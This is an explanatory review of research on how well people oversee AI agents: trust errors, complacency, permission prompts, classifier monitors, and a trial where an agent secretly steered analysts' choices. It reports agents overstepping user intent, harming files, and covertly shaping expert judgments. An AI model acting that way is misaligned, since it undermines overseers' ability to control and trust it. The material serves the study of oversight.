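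How a system presents its answer can matter as much as expertise. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The errors were GPT-4's own, and it was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time when it was wrong, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

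Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find mistakes, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from thinking of a sixth. The second explanation fits the data better, since radiologists resisted bad advice about equally well with or without the reasoning. Each format also had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always for the same patients, so one especially misleading case could have shifted the percentages considerably.

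People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But people can still accept a wrong answer that is easy to verify. The students in the cockpit experiment only had to glance at a gauge, and the investors only had to compare two funds.

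The evidence on fluent writing is thinner. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, some of whom named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias. *Augmentation or erosion* treats this as a reasonable concern but identifies no study that tested it directly. Such a test would need to give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions.

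Time pressure probably matters too, but these medical trials didn't vary it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Time pressure alone can't explain the cockpit result, because the students without the aid also had several tasks and only ten seconds to react to a gauge, and they missed almost nothing.

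### Rejecting good advice

The radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues also failed to follow 6% to 25% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, depending on the format and on whether its explanation was sound. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The two diagnoses differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 32% of the time.

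The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 wrong rejections, so they were not necessarily all under-trust. If it was right in all 71, clinicians rejected 16% of its 450 correct recommendations in these disagreements. By the same reasoning, they accepted between 13% and 33% of its wrong ones. Senior specialists were the most willing to overrule the AI, but they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases when they did.

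In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The doctors may have trusted the model too little, or they may have lacked skill in questioning it. The balance between over-trust and under-trust also varies with the people and the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they said they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice very little.

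### Why these rates don't fit straight into a chain formula

Suppose a coding agent is wrong at 5% of its steps, as before. If the overseer misses 25% of its errors, the lowest rate in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the chance that she misses at least one error in 20 steps is 22%. At the trial's highest rate, 80%, the chance is 56%. That range is too wide to be very useful, and there are reasons to doubt that it includes the true figure for everyday work.

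Errors are much more common in most of these trials than they would be in a system people had chosen to rely on. People have good reason to stay alert when half the advice they see is bad, but they may stop checking an agent's work after it has been right 200 times in a row. They could therefore miss a larger share of rare errors than participants did in these trials.

Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and often that the AI may be wrong, which can have a large effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with help from an AI system that misled them on the most ambiguous ones. At first, people who knew nothing about the system's accuracy got 29% of the ambiguous images wrong. The figure was 20% for those told it was 80% correct and 13% for those told it was 20% wrong, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

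On the other hand, participants may take less care with fictional cases than they would at work, because no patient is at risk. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of clinicians reading electrocardiograms. When the automated reading wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted it in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary medication. That acceptance rate is near the bottom of the experimental range, but it concerns a single type of error that cardiologists know well.

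A separate problem is that using an average miss rate overstates the chance of a slip when overseers differ. If half of a company's overseers miss 10% of errors and the other half miss 70%, the average is 40%. With the same agent, putting that average into the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one slip in 100 steps. The real chances are 39% for the careful overseers and 97% for the careless ones, or 68% on average. The students who followed all six wrong instructions, and the one who followed none, suggest that differences between people can be large.

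The trials are also short, and their cases are unrelated. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients, which is little time to become complacent. A wrong diagnosis for the first patient also did not affect the second patient's case.

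## Do people check less as a chain goes on?

People probably do check less as a chain goes on, but in the main experiment on coding agents they also checked badly from the start. Few researchers have compared how often people overseeing AI agents catch errors early and late in a chain. Older experiments with simulated cockpits and medical scans give reasons to expect a decline, though it may stop before the chain ends.

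### Why attention might fade

People tend to stop watching a machine that behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people spend four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. In some conditions the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, and in others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the failures of a constant system than those of a variable one.

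The constant systems included poor ones, so predictability may make people complacent even when a machine isn't very good. But when people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. This is a reason to worry about developers who start other work while an agent runs, as Park and colleagues observed some doing. Experience may not protect them, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

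Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this in 2005 with a laboratory study of searches for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one search in ten contains one. Experts have the same problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they viewed them in a set where cancer was common.

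Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. In the Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a member of the research team argues that searchers have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also caused more false alarms.

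Reading code is different from searching an image, so these percentages may not carry over to software. If people also miss a larger share of errors in code when errors are rare, that could cancel much of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent's error rate fell by four-fifths, but the overseer's miss rate rose from 12% to 30% because errors had become rare. The number of missed errors would then fall only by half. But the overseer wouldn't necessarily get worse with every step. She might relax over the first few dozen outputs, as she learns how rarely the agent is wrong, and then miss a steady share of its errors.

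Trust can also grow with each success and drop after a visible failure. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators. Each watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

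Average trust was 2.72 when the system made a severe mistake on the last image and 3.35 when it made a mild one. In the military role, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with several conditions in which the final mistake was mild or absent. In the social media role, none of the differences between individual conditions was significant. Participants sometimes forgave early mistakes easily. One wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

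The evidence on timing is weaker than these averages suggest. When Freel and colleagues compared the two directly, a severe mistake at the end didn't reduce trust significantly more than one at the beginning. Earlier research on robots also conflicts, with some experiments finding that late failures do more damage and another finding that severe early ones do. Participants in Freel and colleagues' study also rated their trust only once, after the last image, so the ratings don't show how trust rose along the way or whether anyone would have checked the next image more carefully.

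If visible failures do restore caution, a missed error could reduce it. The developer at the online shop missed an error, but she saw her tests pass and her release go out, so the job looked like a success. She might then check the agent's next job less closely. This would be compounding in the strict sense, since one trust error would make another more likely. But Freel and colleagues studied mistakes that participants could see, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

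### One dangerous command per tester

The largest direct test involves Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In "auto mode", an automated classifier, also made by Anthropic, reviews these actions instead. The company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers.

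The testers thought they were in a general coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published figures imply the following breakdown.

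| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. The testers would have caught few of those, since they refused only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just under 90%.

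Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' scrutiny seems to have declined, but most of the damage comes from how little they caught at the start. In the 20-step example, where the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error getting through would be 57% with a constant catch rate of 17% and 62% with one of 5%, compared with 18% for the original overseer.

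It is also unclear whether individual testers got worse. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that the timing was random. Someone who approves every prompt within a second will reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them all, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

At most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, given the overall catch rate of 13.6% and assuming testers did no better in the middle of a session than at the start. At a 5% catch rate, no more than about 15 of them refused it. The 5% figure is therefore imprecise, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap unless the group was much smaller than 300.

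Even the overall rate is hard to interpret. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces, so it is unclear how many could have recognized a dangerous command. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to support a change to it. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the experiment measures over-trust but not under-trust.

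The classifier probably had an easier test than it would in ordinary work. Anthropic's engineers described an earlier test in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, using 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The engineers wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

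Some people do approve with care, at least for a short time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The results imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

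Several features of Yan's design made the human overseers' task easier. More than a third of the actions were bad, each prompt described what the action would do, and participants had just practised on examples. Eighteen decisions may also be too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance about which kinds of action the agent could take without asking, so they saw only 11 prompts on average. They let through more bad actions than the other groups, mostly by approving them when asked. Fewer prompts didn't guarantee better judgement, although the groups also differed in other ways.

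### What approval rates leave out

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because if only 2% of an agent's requests deserved refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 98% of them. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%, and the rise could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent makes fewer bad requests or that the prompts cover different things.

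The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. Plans come up less often than commands and give people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so many of these rejections may be requests for a different approach rather than corrections of an error. But the contrast with commands suggests that overseers ration their attention, and a study of one type of approval may reveal little about another.

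*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar split. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Applying the testers' 5% catch rate to code review would therefore be a mistake. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and so did those who knew of security or privacy incidents. The developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether anyone's habits had changed.

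Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. These accounts are evidence that people check less as they go on, but they also suggest that growing trust needn't be the cause. A developer with a deadline may approve a command she has doubts about because she needs the work to continue.

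Other users turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run at least some commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A user who turns off all prompts no longer catches bad commands at the approval stage, but this drop in checking won't appear in data on how people answer prompts.

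*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 105 of them, a failure of user review contributed to the damage. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt didn't include enough information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. Because the collection consists of reports of harm, it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

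Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The flagging could also have distorted the comparison. For example, if blocked commands made a session more likely to be flagged, the sample would include more auto-mode sessions in which nothing harmful happened. The comparison also doesn't separate early approvals from late ones, so it doesn't show whether people check less as a chain goes on.

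### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Over months of use, people give Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

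Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and the change could even improve oversight if it directs attention to where errors are likely. There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The default settings required manual approval, so new users may not have changed them yet. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

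A higher interruption rate also doesn't necessarily mean that users catch a larger share of errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Either way, users let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting.

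The rate of interruptions per action may not have risen. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction typically set off five actions when it came from a novice and 12 when it came from an expert. If new users resembled those novices and experienced users resembled those experts, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is a rough check because the analysis rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used the product.

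It does offer some evidence that delegating more isn't neglect. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. However, a model rated expertise from the session transcripts, based partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. People who oversaw a session well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts. A session could also count as a verified success because its code passed tests, as the online shop's faulty discount code did.

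A more direct test would be to plant errors in the work of both groups and count how many each had caught by the end of a task. Without that, we can't tell whether experienced users let through more or fewer errors than beginners.

### Do overseers lose the skill to oversee?

A tired overseer can recover after a break, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents also causes a slower decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared she is when the machine fails. A developer who supervises agents for two years may write little code herself, and would then find it harder to spot a bad change even when rested and paying attention.

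Each part of this is reasonable, but the evidence for the whole is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking, including a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors people catch. They also cite developers who find the work stultifying, and the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues documented, such as treating passing tests as proof. Those accounts describe how people oversee agents now, but not whether the same people used to do it better. Mitchell and colleagues call some of this evidence "initial" and "emerging".

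They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorize actions within a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This explains why approving an agent's actions is hard, but hard work doesn't necessarily erode people's skills. Anthropic's data on interruptions fit the view that people will adapt at least as well. But experts did better in troubled sessions, which suggests that any loss of expertise would be harmful.

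Researchers could test whether supervising agents erodes developers' skill at catching errors by giving them code with the same kinds of seeded errors before and after six months of supervision, and comparing them with developers who kept writing code by hand. They would need to test everyone when rested, to separate lost skill from fatigue. If skill erodes, the effect would build up across many chains, and an experiment confined to one session would miss it.

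Mitchell and colleagues further suggest that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would lead to even more careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues don't document a case of this loop, but Anthropic's experiment shows why approvals would be a poor training signal. If users behave like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Those testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, barely less than the 97% of all commands that users approve in practice.

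## What happens to later steps once an AI suggestion has been accepted?

An accepted suggestion can determine much of what follows, even if nobody makes a mistake afterwards. In the experiment closest to a real chain of decisions, professional analysts mostly adopted an AI agent's early suggestions, which did much to determine their final advice. However, those suggestions weren't wrong, and no published study appears to have planted an error at a known step of an AI-assisted project and tracked whether people caught it later.

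### A data analysis steered by coin flips

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts working with an agent still make the decisions that matter. In this view, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read the results. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

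The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The board thought the service was worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst received data on the farms and worked with Claude Code for about an hour.

They had to make four decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up that option and make the best honest case for it. It wasn't allowed to invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly supported the other option. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation it favoured. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

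Participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The options below come from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the rates come from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
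| How to compare farms | Changes over time in both groups of farms, or one direct comparison adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Farms enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |

A rate of 86% means that roughly 86% of analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it, and roughly 14% chose it when their agent favoured the alternative. Because a coin flip decided which option an agent favoured, the difference of 72 percentage points is due to the agent's leaning and not to the analysts' own preferences or the merits of the options.

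According to 新智元, in 38 of the 200 decisions the analysts stated a preference before the agent made a recommendation. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different choice at two points, and the analyst told it to go ahead with its recommendation.

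More often, analysts stated no view. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

### From four choices to one recommendation

Which recommendation the agent favoured had a smaller and less certain effect on what analysts recommended. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could push analysts into a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, but it was also too uncertain to rule out chance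 (p = 0.110).

The agent had already influenced the analysts' recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, even though the analysts may seem to have kept control of them. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of these recommendations from the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions, without using its leaning on the recommendation itself. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

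The board's threshold links the two. Suppose the service raised yields per hectare by 5% but also led farms to spend more, so yield per unit of cost rose by only 2%. (These figures are invented.) An analyst who accepted the first measure would recommend extending the service, and one who accepted the second would recommend ending it, though both would have read their results correctly. In the trial, each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, and analysts had little left to decide once they had an estimate.

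The four coin flips could produce 16 different analyses. If analysts made each decision independently at the rates in the table, 55% would have ended up with exactly the analysis the flips selected. The share would be higher if some analysts tended to follow the agent throughout.

The 82% figure calls for some caution because Herdağdelen and colleagues describe it as exploratory, and it doesn't cover compromises such as a one-year trial of the service. With at most 50 recommendations to predict, the gap between 61% and 82% amounts to about ten analysts. KIberblick reports that the team registered its plan for the main analysis after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the four decisions is so large that the late registration hardly matters, but the step from those decisions to the recommendation should be tested again.

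### Following the agent was not an error

The 86% can't be used as a miss rate in the chain formula, because a trust error requires an output that is right or wrong, and here both options were defensible. An analyst with no reason to prefer either measure of productivity loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues also contrast their trial with research on over-reliance, which assumes that each question has a correct answer.

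Analysts might also have resisted a suggestion that was plainly wrong. They were experienced in the statistical methods but new to farming, so they could probably spot a faulty calculation more easily than a questionable definition of productivity. The trial therefore shows that an early suggestion can affect decisions through to the end of a chain, but not whether an early error would persist as far, since some errors are easy to notice.

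The trial also doesn't show that accepting one suggestion made the next easier to accept. If it did, analysts should have followed the agent more often as they went on, but the rates, in the order the table lists them, are 92%, 82%, 81% and 90%. This is weak evidence, because the decisions differed and analysts may have made them in another order. But the recommendation could follow from the earlier choices even if the analysts' trust in the agent never changed.

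Agents in ordinary use are not randomly assigned a side, but they still favor some options. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A model may therefore push all the teams that rely on it toward the same choices. If those choices suited a problem badly, many separate analyses could go wrong in the same way, and their agreement would look reassuring.

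The analysts' written explanations would not have helped a later reviewer much because, read on their own, they looked like 50 independent expert judgements. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They weren't necessarily hiding anything or deceiving themselves. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person can adopt a good argument without thinking that its origin is part of the answer. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

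Analysts' confidence didn't indicate whether they had followed the agent, either. On a scale where 100 meant staking one's professional reputation on the conclusion, those who followed it on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

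### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers found serious flaws in method or coding in six of their 11 analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the agent's contribution, because the 11 chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned to do so. They may have had less practice with this sort of coding or differed in some other way that affected their work. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the analysts would have done better to ignore the agent. The agent may have removed many ordinary mistakes from the analysis while also making choices for the analysts where no option was wrong.

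In a chain, those two effects work against each other. Fewer coding errors mean fewer mistakes at each step, but the more early choices an overseer leaves to the agent, the more the final result depends on decisions she never really made. Turner argues that such decisions can change a recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't find anything to correct.

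### An early error that makes the results look better

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to following a real error. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for 30 minutes. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Their task, which the company had once given to applicants for data science jobs, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

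The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so, so participants had to invent a stand-in, such as a score for how likely each person seemed to leave. Without human direction, the agent typically built that score from the same information it later used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model will be very accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule, a problem statisticians call label leakage.

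Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a trained model. Eleven of those models had label leakage, and none of the people who produced them noticed. Four of the 11 described themselves as experts in data science, and seven were novices. Only two of the 20 participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

Here, the faulty label came early, and its effect on later steps hid the error by making the work look successful. People would presumably have looked for a cause if the model had predicted badly, but with accuracy of around 90% they had no reason to. Two participants did ask for a further check. One had agents criticize each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither found the leakage.

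The evidence that delegation made matters worse is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People who left the agent to build the model averaged 52% for validity, and those who steered the process by hand averaged 62%. But the paper reports no significant correlation between delegation and validity, and with 17 notebooks scored, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. Experts were also over-represented among those who steered by hand, so their knowledge may have mattered more than how they worked.

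The link between delegation and understanding is much stronger. The more closely people directed the agent, the better they could explain their own model afterwards (a correlation of 0.73), but the less of the task they finished (−0.59). A person who doesn't know how an early step works will struggle to trace a later problem back to it. One data scientist said that if AI builds the whole process, "it's difficult for me to go back". A software engineer made a similar complaint about agents that produce a lot of code at once.

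Even among the eight experts, three couldn't answer any of the questions about their own work. One of the three had given the job to several agents running in parallel, planned to inspect the result at the end, and ran out of time to do so.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses. Participants had half an hour for a task that normally took applicants several days, and with more time someone might have found the leakage. The study also had no comparison group that started with a sound label, so it can't show how much the early error changed people's later checking.

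### What an accepted error does to the agent

An agent works from a record of the job so far, and an error that the overseer accepts becomes part of that record. The agent may then do later steps correctly but base them on the error, or it may do them less well.

Sinha and colleagues found this loss of skill in their running-total experiment, but not in the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. Many coding agents now use such models, including the one in the analyst trial. If the Qwen3 result holds for them, a general loss of skill may be a smaller problem than it was for earlier models.

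Reasoning helps an agent less when it starts from a false assumption. A capable agent may even make a mistake like the online shop's tax assumption harder to find, because it will apply the assumption consistently in the code, tests and documentation, whereas a weaker agent might contradict itself and give the overseer a clue.

In many tools, a rejected output stays in the conversation, followed by the overseer's objection and a new attempt. For models that become less accurate when their own mistakes remain in the conversation, a correctly rejected error might still do some harm. Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether a correction cancels this effect.

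Agents also pass errors to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) reported that groups of agents amplified errors 17.2 times when they worked independently, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent coordinated them. This supports the view that a check between agents limits the spread of mistakes. But the figures compare whole systems in which no person approves anything. They don't measure what happens after a human overseer accepts one wrong output, so multiplying a person's miss rate by 17 would be a mistake.

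### Does trust earned at one stage spread to the next?

Early steps could also affect later ones by leading users to trust work they can't evaluate. An agent might tidy a spreadsheet and draw a clear chart, both of which its user can judge, and then fit a statistical model, which she can't. If she accepts the model because the chart was good, her trust lacks specificity, in the terms Lee and See introduced.

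There is only indirect evidence that success with AI at an early stage makes people trust it more at later ones, but people often treat this as established. Ma and colleagues asked participants before the session how much they trusted AI with data science. Those who trusted it more were more confident in the work they handed in (a correlation of 0.68), though that work was neither more valid nor more complete. Their confidence seems to have come partly from an attitude they already had, as one would expect if trust carries over between tasks. This result doesn't show that early success created that trust.

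When users can't evaluate a stage, their reliance on AI may reflect a lack of alternatives more than trust carried over from earlier stages. Two of the same participants, both designers, relied on AI because they lacked the knowledge to do otherwise. One trusted AI less than anyone else in the study but said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to". The other spent the session asking questions and concluded that at some point "I just have to trust it and let it go". By contrast, a data scientist with high trust in AI, who normally read only summaries of an agent's work, checked more closely because the data were unfamiliar.

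*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) looks at whether a preference for an AI adviser extends to new situations. Participants saw how three advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas. One agreed with both the decision that a participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one with the decision only, and one with the reasons only. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult on new tasks, allow to draft a message or allow to act for them. The study doesn't measure whether people check the adviser's later work less. Stated choices may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the study by Ma and colleagues, seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved.

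A proper test would vary the early stage and keep the later one fixed. Everyone would receive the same flawed statistical model, but the agent would first show one group a good chart, another a visibly poor one, and a third no chart. If the good-chart group caught fewer flaws in the model than the no-chart group, trust would have spread from the chart to the model. The no-chart group would be needed because a poor chart might make people suspicious of everything that followed, which would also create a gap between the other two groups.

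### Which errors come to light later?

An accepted error comes to light only if someone expects a different result and looks at the actual one. A call to a function that doesn't exist meets both conditions, because the developer expects the program to run and investigates when it stops. The wrong tax assumption at the online shop fails the first, because the tests were based on the same assumption and their results surprised no one.

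Label leakage is even harder to notice. Predictions about something as uncertain as resignations shouldn't have been that accurate, but the high accuracy was a pleasant surprise, and recognizing it as suspicious took some idea of what a realistic result would look like. Although the instructions pointed out the missing information, eight of the 20 participants couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left.

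Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed plan and a flawed analysis to review without AI. More than half caught most of the flaws that were visible in the wording. For example, 70% objected to the exclusion of people who didn't use the software under study. Almost nobody caught flaws that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. One passage interpreted a negative correlation that was actually −0.005, or practically zero, and no participant pointed this out. One designer read carefully through an agent's output but admitted that she couldn't pick out the problems.

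These results suggest that an error becomes harder to find as it moves along a chain. At first it may be a statement the overseer can question, such as "prices include tax". A few steps later it has become a number or a test result, and the overseer has to work backwards to find the assumption behind it. A summary can omit the assumption entirely. This is another reason to distrust a single recovery rate for all errors.

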